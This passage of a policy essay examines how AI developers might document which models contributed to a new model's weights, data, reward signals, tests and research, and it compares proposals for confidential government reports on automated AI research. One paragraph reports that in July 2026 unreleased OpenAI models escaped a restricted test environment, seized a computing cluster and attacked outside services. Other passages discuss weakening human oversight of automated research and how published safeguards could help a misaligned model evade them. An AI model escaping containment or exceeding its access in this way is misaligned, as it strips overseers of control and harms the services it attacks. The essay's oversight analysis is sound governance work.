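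Under SPDX, a teacher model that wrote training text would most naturally appear in the dataset profile as a source of the data. Data provenance standards would treat it similarly. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, publishes one such standard, and the Data Provenance Initiative, a research collective, traces the sources and licences of popular training datasets. Both cover datasets, which suits a teacher that wrote a million mathematics solutions, but an AI judge that scored answers during training may leave no dataset to describe.

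A developer could mention the judge in SPDX's general description of training, or add a custom field for it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026), for example, adds custom fields to CycloneDX for research on sensitive data. But a program that searches other developers' records won't find the judge unless all the developers use the same field.

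G7 governments came closer to a common list in May 2026, when the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for AI bills of materials, with some examples of what each should contain. The table matches these elements to the five kinds of contribution.

| Contribution | Closest G7 element | What has no field |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's lineage, including the model it was fine-tuned from | Nothing important |
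| Data | Lineage, for distillation; the methods used to create synthetic data; the software used to label or filter a dataset | Each model's share of the data |
| Reward signals | A general description of the training techniques | The AI judge and what it scored |
| Evaluation | The datasets used for testing | The model that wrote or graded the tests |
| Research work | None | All of it |

The G7 list is better than the EU's public summary in one respect, because a model that filtered or labelled the training data could count as software used to prepare the dataset. But the list has no field for identifying models that contributed to reward signals, evaluation or research work.

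A small addition could fix part of this. Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) propose a seven-field record in *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*. One field gives the type of link between two models, such as base model, teacher or evaluator. Another grades the evidence for the link, so that a reader can distinguish an explicit statement from a guess based on a family name. In their worked example, the small reasoning model MobileLLM-R1-360M has the link "fine-tuned from" and the highest grade of evidence, because its Hugging Face page identifies the exact base model. The list of link types could also include "reward judge", "test grader" and "research assistant".

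### A record for Model C

Here is what a complete record might look like for the invented Model C, with made-up numbers.

| Contribution and stage | Contributing model | Share | Human checks | Known faults | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | None | – | – | – | – |
| Data, pretraining | Model A, version 2.1 | Rewrote 12% of the tokens | Staff compared 5,000 pages with the originals | Sometimes drops units from tables | March 2026 |
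| Reward signals, reinforcement learning | Model B, version 1.4 | Gave 70% of the scores; ordinary programs gave the rest | Staff rescored 2,000 answers and agreed on 91% | Favours long answers | June 2026 |
| Evaluation, safety tests before release | Model B, version 1.4 | Wrote 80% of the tests and graded all of them | Staff regraded 100 results | None known | August 2026 |
| Research work | None | – | – | – | – |

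The record would also link to the records of Model A and Model B. A developer that enters "none" is making a claim that could be wrong, so a blank must not mean the same thing. A developer that hadn't kept track of who or what wrote its training code should enter "unknown". One that wanted to protect a trade secret could enter "withheld", and readers would at least know that something was missing.

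Suppose an outside researcher finds, three months after Model C's release, that version 1.4 of Model B overlooks dangerous medical advice if the answer begins by telling the reader to consult a doctor.

Model C's developer first checks whether it used a version of Model B that had the fault. Version 1.4, which had it, graded all of Model C's safety tests, so the results on medical questions are no longer reliable. If the developer saved Model C's answers, people can regrade them fairly quickly. Model B also wrote most of the tests and may have written few that would expose this fault, so the developer needs some new medical questions.

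The training scores are a more serious problem. Model B gave 70% of them, and may have rewarded Model C for adding a disclaimer to dangerous advice instead of leaving the advice out. Regrading old tests won't fix that, so the developer has to test Model C's current behaviour on medical questions, with people or an unaffected model as graders, and retrain it if it does badly.

The human checks do little to rule out such errors. If 1% of the 2,000 rescored answers were medical answers with a disclaimer, Model B could have misscored all 20 and still agreed with staff on 91% of the full set.

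Model A's rewritten text needs no new checks unless Model A's own record lists Model B as a contributor. The developer then adds the fault to Model C's record, where anyone who has trained on Model C's output can find it. The developer can use the record to decide which tests to run, but only the tests can show whether the fault passed from Model B to Model C. A developer whose documentation said only "synthetic data" wouldn't know that Model B had been involved.

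### Following the links

One objection is that these records would soon become unmanageable. If every model had five contributing models and no ancestor appeared twice, four generations would come to 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 entries. Real lineages overlap a good deal, but the number would still grow quickly.

Supporters can reply that each developer need only list its model's direct parents, meaning the models it used itself. Model C's record links to Model A's, which links to the records of its own parents, and a program can follow the links when someone needs the full lineage. CISA already allows this for software, where authors can either list every component in one document or link to a separate list for each one.

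The weakness of a chain is that one broken link makes it incomplete. If nine out of ten links worked and failures were independent, a chain of five links would be complete only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Stalnaker reconstructed 53,151 chains from the base models that developers had declared on Hugging Face. The chains averaged 6.2 models, or about five links, and the longest had 40 models.

Most of the gaps exist because developers never made the links. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model in their structured metadata and only 7.1% named a training dataset. Some of the models that listed no base model were presumably trained from scratch. But Lu and colleagues searched mainly for compact and derived models, many of which should have had a parent model, and found that only 53.5% of 191,375 named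 one.

Some of the missing information is in the text of the model cards. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used 2,055 test cases in which the true base model was known but the structured field had been removed. A simple program that picked out the model names mentioned in the card found the right one in 54.3% of cases. That is useful for repairing old records, but it leaves nearly half of the links missing. The test covered only base models, not teachers or judges.

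When developers declare a base model, it can usually be identified. Stalnaker couldn't trace 2,501 declarations, compared with 274,104 pairs that did resolve. More often, in 16,477 cases, the developer gave a model's name without its owner, such as "roberta-base", which 40 different models shared. Another 596 models had been renamed. In 675 cases a model was listed as its own parent, so a program following the link would loop.

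Hugging Face could prevent many of these mostly clerical problems by requiring permanent identifiers and rejecting impossible links. Stalnaker points out that nobody notices the mistakes now because a model runs just as well with the wrong parent in its documentation, whereas a program with a wrong list of components often won't install.

Links to teacher models are documented less well than links to base models. When Stalnaker collected the data, Hugging Face had no standard way to record that a developer had trained on another model's outputs. In 1,416 cases, a developer had entered a model in the field for datasets. Some may have been trying to report a teacher and others may have used the wrong field, but the metadata doesn't show which.

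Better formats won't help much if developers leave the fields empty. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate CycloneDX records for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The records scored 54 out of 100 for completeness on average, and none scored above 69. Only 39% named a training dataset. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were meaningful. The field for training information was empty in every record, probably because of the tool's limits as well as developers' omissions.

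Recording contributions during training would be more reliable than reconstructing them afterwards. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a tool that generates the record as the model trains. According to the paper, most mainstream training platforms have no built-in way to verify which data and code a developer used, or to prevent later changes to the record. Such a tool would cover only what happens on the training platform, so an engineer who asks a chatbot to design an experiment would still have to report that separately.

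Hugging Face is a hard test for a public record because many of its users are hobbyists, no one requires them to fill in the fields, and in 83% of Stalnaker's chains the owner of the last model owned none of the earlier ones. A few dozen large companies with a legal duty to report should do better, and they own many of their models' parents. But those parents are often unreleased and have no public record to link to. CISA accepts links in place of a full list only if the reader can open all of them. For an unreleased parent, the developer would have to copy the relevant entries into the new model's record, including the parent's own parents and known faults, or mark them as withheld.

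## The case for confidential reports to government on automated research

Some researchers and advocates care more about how much of a developer's research is now done by AI than about which models contributed to a new one. They think developers should report this regularly, with most of the information going to the government in confidence. A lineage record has a row for research work, but the record describes one finished model, and they want to know what is happening inside the company before a model is finished.

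### Less oversight, and less evidence outside

People who write the code and design the experiments themselves know what was done and why. As models take over the work, people know less about how it was done. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the problem with AI researchers, forecasters and people from government. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that participants had two main worries.

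The first worry was that human oversight would probably decline. Researchers already struggle to understand what today's models produce, though people could in principle check everything a model contributes. Automated research would also produce fewer results that people can read, and competition would leave less time to read them. The second was that faster progress would give everyone less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond. Both problems grow with automation, so outsiders need more information as the company's own staff understand less.

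Most of the evidence about automated research is inside the AI companies. Developers often use a new model in their own research before they release it. One workshop participant from a leading AI company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Outsiders would normally learn of such work only if the company chose to tell them. In the scenario that most concerned workshop participants, research accelerates enormously in secret, and outsiders find out when the resulting systems start to act in the world.

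In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an August 2026 report from the think tank Institute for Progress, points out that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

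Some workshop participants expected rapid progress towards very advanced AI, and others expected progress to level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues concede that better data may not resolve this disagreement, because the two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works. If agents ran 60% of a company's experiments, one group might see the start of a runaway process and the other a better software tool. But participants broadly agreed that the extreme scenarios were possible and justified preparing now, which is hard to do without any data.

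Support for reporting has since spread. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that policymakers consider requiring standard reports to governments and outside auditors, covering the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of efficiency improvements. Alan Chan and Christoph Winter wrote the paper with many co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

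### The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation

The most detailed plan comes from a US advocacy group. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes a federal law with binding safety standards, government examinations and regular reports on research automation. It would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

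- it has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations
- it has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year

The first figure is the same as in SB 53. Meta's Llama 3.1 would have fallen well short of it. The regulator would have to review the figure on a fixed cycle, because more efficient training may let smaller runs match today's best models.

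The duty to report falls on the whole company, so it covers research that never leads to a release. The group had already argued for targeting developers in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). It reasoned that the abilities of today's systems come from combining base models, computing power and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. That reasoning applies especially well to research automation, because one experiment can inform several later models.

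The reporting schedule comes from US securities law. Public companies file a 10-Q report every quarter and an 8-K when something important happens. Under the blueprint, AI developers would likewise report on research automation every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. With quarterly reports alone, a jump in automation in early April could go unreported until after the end of June. In a material-change filing, developers would also state which responses in their own safety frameworks the change had activated.

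Congress would write four broad categories of activity into the law, and the regulator would work out the details. The main figure in each category would be the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. A company that used 10 million chip-hours on one category in a quarter, including 3 million for agents working on their own, would report 30%. This figure doesn't measure what share of the ideas came from AI, but an auditor can check it against the data centre's logs. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement.

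Developers would also report review-sampling rates, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. This figure can mislead if nobody asks what the examination involved. If agents submit 400 code changes a day and one engineer approves them all, the engineer has 72 seconds for each change in an eight-hour workday. The company could report a review rate of 100% even though nobody had read most of the code properly.

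The blueprint therefore pairs the rate with four tests of whether human oversight is meaningful:

- People can intervene in an AI system's outputs or actions before these enter the wider research, and actually do so.
- The volume and speed of the work still allow a supervisor to assess each automated action properly.
- The supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe.
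- The review procedures give people material control over decisions that the system makes autonomously.

The engineer with 72 seconds fails the second test. The first test is harder to pass than it looks because of the words "and do". A company whose reviewers had never stopped anything would struggle to show that they could. The fourth test is vaguer, and a company might claim to pass it by pointing to a written policy unless the regulator defined "material control" carefully.

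The blueprint would keep the filings secret and exempt trade secrets in them from freedom of information requests. Developers would publish summaries for only one of the four categories, "safety, evaluation, and oversight", which the group considers less commercially sensitive than the others and more useful to the public. The government would also publish an annual report combining information from all the companies.

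Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep the required records. They could correct honest mistakes without penalty, and would never be penalised for a truthful disclosure alone. This should encourage candour, but only to a degree, because a worrying filing could still prompt an examination whose findings could count against the developer.

Experience with the securities model is mixed. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) examined more than 7,800 8-K filings that discussed AI and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. Requiring specific figures instead of a free description would leave developers less room for such positive reporting. But the developer would still make the first decision about whether a change was material, and the blueprint doesn't say how large a change has to be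 to count. Very few people would see the confidential AI filings, whereas investors and journalists can compare a company's public 8-K with what they know from other sources.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, wrote to Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They asked for mandatory, independent audits, so Americans for Responsible Innovation clearly doesn't expect reports to be enough.

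In October it returned to reporting with a proposal that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, connected the proposal's timing to a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which is shaping the government's relationship with developers. The August blueprint had described standards, examinations and reporting as inseparable, but the October proposal puts reporting forward on its own, when the administration as well as Congress could take it up.

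### What other proposals would have developers report

Three other proposals call for similar information but differ on who should see it. One is *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a workshop at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. It sets out questions that developers should answer about the models they use for their own research, training data and testing.

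| Proposal | What developers would report | To whom | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Compute shares, review rates and the state of human oversight | The government, with public summaries in one category | Every quarter, and within four business days of a material change |
| Toner and colleagues | Indicators of general ability, ability at AI research, and automation inside companies | Policymakers, who could choose among several ways to get it | More systematically than today's voluntary releases |
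| Institute for Progress | Progress in AI, research automation, risk management, incidents and the rules that models should follow | Mostly the public | No fixed schedule for the automation figures |
| Charnock and colleagues | Internal models' abilities, uses, safeguards and governance | A summary for the public, with details for regulators and trusted outsiders | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change |

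They disagree most clearly about figures on computing. The Institute for Progress would like companies to publish how they divide their computing power between pretraining, reinforcement learning, other research and serving customers. It argues that leading companies in the US and China probably already know most of the general technical facts, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs the company's commercial concerns.

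Charnock and colleagues are more cautious. If one company revealed that it had shifted a large share of its computing to internal research, its competitors might feel forced to make the same shift. Published details of safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model get around them. Companies might look less closely at their own practices if they had to publish whatever they found. These are good reasons to keep some details private, though they apply less to a broad statement about what models do and how often people check them.

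The Institute for Progress would prefer companies to publish automation figures, but it doesn't want a law that compels them to. It would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. For the rest, it hopes that employees and industry bodies will revive the openness of 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training data in detail. The EU's experience gives little reason to expect this, since hardly any developers published their training summaries until fines were close. A legal duty to report confidentially could produce more information than a voluntary norm of publication.

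Charnock and colleagues come closest to asking about lineage. They want to know whether internal models are fine-tuned or distilled versions of public ones, partly so that outsiders can trace traits across generations. They also ask what tasks the models do, with training data and evaluation among the examples. But they expect some companies to find the full list too much, and suggest four questions to answer first:

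- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards are in place
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

A company that answered only these would say nothing about which models had contributed to which.

They also considered putting the information in each new model's system card. This would show how internal models had helped to build the released model, which is close to a lineage record, but it would miss research that wasn't tied to a particular model, so they preferred regular reports. Regular reports suit monitoring a company's research, but they make it harder to work out afterwards what went into a single model.

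### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would require developers to report more, though none had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, comes closest to the confidential reports that these advocates want. According to the Institute for Progress, it would require developers to periodically send the Commerce Department a summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether these involved internal use. Their public safety frameworks would also have to explain how they review risk assessments before deploying a model internally.

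A developer could discuss automation in its risk assessment, but none of these duties requires it to report how much of the research AI does. The Institute for Progress notes that the bill regulates much more than disclosure.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, addresses research automation more directly. It would require a developer to report on an internal model that had shown, "when unprompted", the ability to materially accelerate or automate AI development. These reports would warn the government when a model first showed this ability, but they wouldn't show how widely the company then used the model, which quarterly figures are meant to show.

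Other bills are mainly about public disclosure. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), as the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) summarises it, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set requirements for information on training data sources and training methods. The FTC could use that power to ask about synthetic data and the models that generated it. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, and its spokesman said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* that transparency encourages companies to "race to the top" on safety. The group evidently wants reports on research automation to be confidential, but not disclosures in general.

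In September, four senators from both parties announced another transparency bill that the FTC would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Two House members released a draft bill in June that would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would also stop states from making or enforcing laws on AI model development for three years. That could suspend the risk summaries California already receives, so the government would learn more only if the federal reports were at least as good.

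The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would matter to any of these schemes because employees are among the few people who might notice a false filing when only the company and its regulator can read it. Any of the bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Who is left uninformed

The obvious objection to confidential reports is that most people affected by a faulty model would never see them. The researchers who built on PLIP, the pathology model trained on suspect images, needed to know where their own models had come from. A secret filing about automation at a large company would not have helped them. Supporters can fairly answer that these reports are meant to help the government act, since only a government can order a company to stop. The August blueprint would let senior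 officials halt dangerous development for 72 hours, and longer if they asked a court for an extension in that time.

Supporters can also point to the information that would become public. The annual report would probably be the less informative part, because the law would cover only a handful of companies. If five developers averaged 60% autonomous work, all five might be at 60%, or one might be at 100% and the others at 50%. The regulator could hardly say which without exposing one company's figures.

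The public summaries on safety and evaluation could be more useful. A developer might have to reveal that models graded nearly all of its safety tests and that staff checked only a few of the results. The EU's public summary doesn't cover this. The summaries' usefulness would depend largely on how much detail the regulator required, because developers have given vague answers to the questions they already face.

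Independent researchers, who disagree about whether automation is speeding up AI progress, would still lack the best evidence because it would go to officials who couldn't share it. Officials may also struggle to interpret it. The Institute for Progress thinks the government lacks the institutions to keep up with developments in this area, and wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Charnock and colleagues' compromise, in which trusted outside evaluators also see the details, would help with both problems.

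### What a filing would show about Model C

Suppose the developer of the invented Model C is large enough for the August blueprint to cover. Model A rewrote training text in March, Model B scored answers in June, and Model B wrote and graded safety tests in August. That work falls in three quarters, so the regulator would see it in three separate filings, each also covering work on every other model the company was developing.

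The third filing would be the most informative. It would give the share of computing in the safety category that went to autonomous work, and the share of results that staff examined. If Model B had graded 10,000 test results and staff had regraded 100 of them, the second share would be 1%. The regulator could ask why the figure was so low, and the public would see at least a summary. But the filing would come after the end of September, when Model C might already be on the market. The filings for the first two quarters might not count the rewriting and scoring, depending on how the regulator defined the other categories.

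Then the outside researcher discovers that version 1.4 of Model B overlooks dangerous medical advice. The blueprint doesn't require the developer to name Model B in a filing or to connect it with Model C. The regulator could demand the company's internal records and probably find the connection, but people who use Model C, or who have trained another model on its output, couldn't demand those records. They might learn from the public summary that the company relied heavily on automated grading, but they would have no way to tell that this fault affected them.

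Model C is also an awkward example for these filings because no AI did any of the research for it. If agents based on Model B had instead run half of the experiments that decided how to train Model C, the last row of the lineage record would change from "none" to "Model B, version 1.4", with a share of 50%. The regulator could then learn from the filings that agents' share of the company's research computing had risen from a tenth to a half in three months, while engineers were reading one result in fifty. If that rise counted as a material change, the company would report it to the regulator within four business days of discovering it, quite possibly before Model C existed.

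## The case for keeping disclosure short

Lineage records and quarterly filings would require developers to document much of how they work. A third view is that the law should require only a few facts about each model and let developers decide whether to publish more. Its supporters worry that requiring more could expose trade secrets, impose costs on small companies, help rivals, and discourage developers from looking for faults they would have to report.

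Matt Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, sets out this view for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has money riding on how much the law asks of them. Perault suggests requiring the developer of a base model to publish a short fact sheet with each release. It could contain:

- the date at which the model's knowledge ends
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
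- the location of the company's headquarters
- links to the terms of service
- scores on well-established benchmarks

The developer would have to update the sheet when it learned that something important had changed or was wrong. Disclosing details of the training data, the names of third-party contributors, results from simulated attacks and forecasts of harm would stay voluntary. Companies that fine-tune someone else's model would have to supply, at most, facts they know themselves, such as their location.

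A sheet like this for the invented Model C would mention neither Model A nor Model B. Perault wants facts that help people choose a model and use it well. Someone who needs help with a tax form doesn't much care which model scored Model C's practice answers, though someone who has trained another model on Model C's output does. Perault says a required fact should be useful, factual, uncontroversial and cheap to supply. "Model B graded the safety tests" meets at least the last three requirements.

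### Trade secrets

A company may spend months finding a training recipe that works, and it loses its advantage if rivals can read the recipe. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that US law generally treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

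Parts of a lineage record could meet that definition. Suppose Model C's developer tried rewriting 5%, 12% and 30% of the pretraining text and found that 12% worked best. The sample record for Model C includes that figure, so publishing the record would reveal the result of all three experiments. Disclosing that Model B produced 70% of the training scores could reveal just as much.

The names of contributing models are harder to defend as secrets. OpenAI has already published three for GPT-6 Astra, and naming a widely used teacher model reveals little. For weights and evaluation, the record would mostly contain each model's name and role anyway. A developer might also want to hide a teacher model whose terms of use forbade the training, but that has little to do with protecting an invention.

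### xAI's case against California

A court is already considering some of these arguments. On 29 December 2025, three days before California's AB 2013 took effect, xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) sued the state's attorney general. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the law forces the company to speak and is too vague.

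The trade secrets claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. The Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property, but a company must show that it could reasonably expect secrecy under the laws in force when it developed the information. xAI has some basis for arguing this, because AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, well before it became law.

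But xAI must also show that a high-level summary would reveal a real secret. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing, and xAI posted one the day after it sued, saying that the summary revealed no trade secrets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that District Judge Jesus Bernal found xAI's claim too abstract. xAI had argued that differences between companies' datasets matter, but hadn't said that its own were unique or cleaned in a distinctive way. A developer fighting a lineage record would presumably have to be just as specific, and could do so more easily about the proportions of a data mix than about the name of a test grader.

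The speech claim is stronger. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak as well as its power to silence one. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

- Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Few laws survive it.
- The *Central Hudson* test, for commercial speech, requires a law to advance a substantial interest directly and to go no further than necessary.
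- The *Zauderer* test covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, and most such laws survive.

xAI wants strict scrutiny. California wants the most lenient test and describes the summaries as "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Bernal chose the middle one, reasoning that the summaries help people compare products, and on 4 March 2026 refused to block the law while the case continues. But Bernal also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on speech, because it wasn't yet clear whether AB 2013 demands more than it needs to.

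Perault relies on two cases in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked state disclosure rules. One rule required online services to assess the risks they posed to children, and the other required social media companies to report on how they moderated content. In both cases the court objected that companies had to give opinions on contested subjects. Perault expects mandatory forecasts of AI risk to fail for the same reason.

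Most of a lineage record would be less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it would state facts about a product, such as "Model A rewrote part of the pretraining text." Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for this kind of disclosure. An entry on how far a fault in Model B had affected Model C would be closer to an opinion, and company-wide figures on automated research would be harder to link to anything a customer buys. Sending those figures to the government in confidence might not remove the legal risk, because the court in the child safety case applied the First Amendment to reports that only the government would see.

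The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeals court rules.

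In xAI's case against California, a broad ruling on speech could endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would mostly threaten AB 2013. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose group filed a brief against xAI, thinks the courts will probably favour California.

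### The cost to small companies

Perault argues that if the law punishes wrong or incomplete answers, a company has to pay people to make sure its answers are accurate and complete. Large companies already have lawyers to do this, but a startup may have none and may face different rules in every state where it has customers. Suppose an accurate record costs $200,000 to prepare and check. That is 0.04% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 10% for one that takes in $2 million. Perault concludes that heavy disclosure rules would leave the market to the largest companies.

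This argument is a fair criticism of AB 2013. Popular AI points out that the law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open models. It also covers anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, which can include fine-tuning.

SB 53 exempts small companies from most of its duties, and the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would exempt them altogether, so the argument about startups is weak against proposals like these. But small developers can also spread faults, and the exemption would probably have covered the developers of PLIP, the pathology model whose descendants were hard to find.

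The effort of disclosure also depends on the kind of contribution. A startup that fine-tunes an open model knows which one it started from and can report that in a line. If it needs to list only direct parents, it doesn't have to investigate how someone else built the base model, which is the work Perault most wants to spare it. Naming an AI judge or a test grader is nearly as easy. Working out each model's share of the data requires proper records, and research work is the hardest to report because engineers may consult several models in an afternoon without noting which one suggested what. A rule for small companies could require names for the first four kinds and leave out research work and all percentages.

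Protection for honest mistakes would reduce legal costs further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours that, except in some serious or bad-faith cases, can reduce or remove the penalty for a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. A startup that had entered the wrong version of a teacher model could then correct the entry without much fear. Keeping the records would still cost money, but far less than making certain that they contain no errors.

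### Help for rivals

Disclosure can help competitors even when no court would recognise the information as a trade secret. A description of how a developer generated its synthetic data, or of what its AI judge rewarded, is partly a set of instructions that other companies, foreign or domestic, could follow.

Some of the best evidence for keeping disclosure short comes from an advocate of more openness, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and the companies that build them. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that competitors learn about each other's work mainly through public documents, because companies find it hard to share details privately. Cotra counts this as a benefit because it lets good safety methods spread. But a public lineage record would also spread methods for making models more capable.

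Cotra also says that researchers who read rivals' system cards for practical help usually find too little detail. If a long system card rarely contains enough to copy a method, a list of names and roles should contain even less. The table separates the facts that would help a rival least from those that would help most.

| Contribution | Less useful to a rival | More useful to a rival |
|---|---|---|
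| Weights | The name of the starting model | How the developer trained it further |
| Data | Which model wrote or rewrote the text | The prompts, filters and proportions |
| Reward signals | Which model judged the answers | The rubrics and how the scores were combined |
| Evaluation | Which model wrote or graded the tests | The unpublished test questions |
| Research work | Which models helped, and with what | The experiments and their results |

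Naming the earlier models has some value. If three leading developers all named the same judge model, a fourth would probably try it, though it would still have to work out what to ask the judge.

This division suits tiered access, in which the public sees the first column and a smaller group can also see the second. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured something similar for models of AI risk, with broad findings shared widely and details kept for trusted technical bodies. They also suggested that a risk model's structure is often more useful to outsiders than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. The same is probably true of lineage, because someone tracing a fault mainly needs to know which model did what.

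Restricted access hampered METR's work on its May 2026 report about the risk of losing control of AI. METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, says that METR couldn't ask them to describe their training in detail, because every question needed an obvious connection to the risk. The companies decided what to redact, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss the answers. When others saw the material, they raised points that the first group had missed.

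Even so, Cotra doubts that full openness is realistic, since it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the US lead over China. The copying argument therefore supports withholding prompts, rubrics and exact proportions, but it does little to justify leaving Model B's name out of Model C's record.

### Discouraged looking

A developer that must publish every fault it finds may prefer not to search. The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2012) modelled this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, companies choose how much to learn about the dangers of their products. For any given amount of knowledge, consumers are better off if companies have to share it. But companies learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad news, so voluntary disclosure could be better for society overall.

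In a hypothetical case, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its AI judge has a serious fault, and a proper check costs $1 million. A clean result would bring in $3 million of extra business, while publishing a fault would cost the developer $10 million. If the developer says nothing, customers can't tell whether it found a fault or never checked.

- With voluntary disclosure, the expected gain from checking is 0.8 × 3 − 1 = $1.4 million, so the developer checks.
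- With mandatory disclosure, it is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −$0.6 million, so the developer doesn't.

The result depends on who pays for harm. In a 2006 version of the paper, Polinsky and Shavell found that it still holds if companies pay only when negligent. If companies must pay for harm regardless of fault, the two disclosure rules work equally well, because customers who expect compensation have no reason to avoid a risky product.

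METR raised the same concern about AI developers in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues, who think most of the risks of disclosure are manageable.

Voluntary disclosure has a similar problem, though. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that without a duty to document dangers, companies tend to avoid writing them down, because a written warning can later be used against them in court. A company that fears its own records therefore has a reason not to investigate whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary, so comparing the two may make voluntary disclosure look better than it is.

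There is also some evidence that disclosure makes companies safer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. It also cites a case in which AI companies narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an outside audit made the gaps public. Neither case quite answers the objection, because these companies couldn't avoid bad results by not looking for them. Mines already had to report injuries to a safety regulator, and outsiders did the AI audit.

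The objection applies to only part of the lineage record. Model C's developer knows without investigating that it chose Model B to grade the safety tests, so a duty to disclose this gives it no reason to avoid finding out. The same is true of the names and roles of models that supplied weights, data and reward signals. Research work is a partial exception, because a company could choose not to log how its staff use AI.

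The columns for known faults and human checks are more exposed. A safe harbour would help only with the legal penalties. If $4 million of the $10 million loss in the example were fines, waiving them would raise the expected gain from −$0.6 million to $0.2 million, just enough to make checking worthwhile. If the whole loss came from customers leaving, the safe harbour would change nothing. Reporting faults to a regulator in confidence could prevent some of that loss, but people who had built on the model would not be told about the faults.

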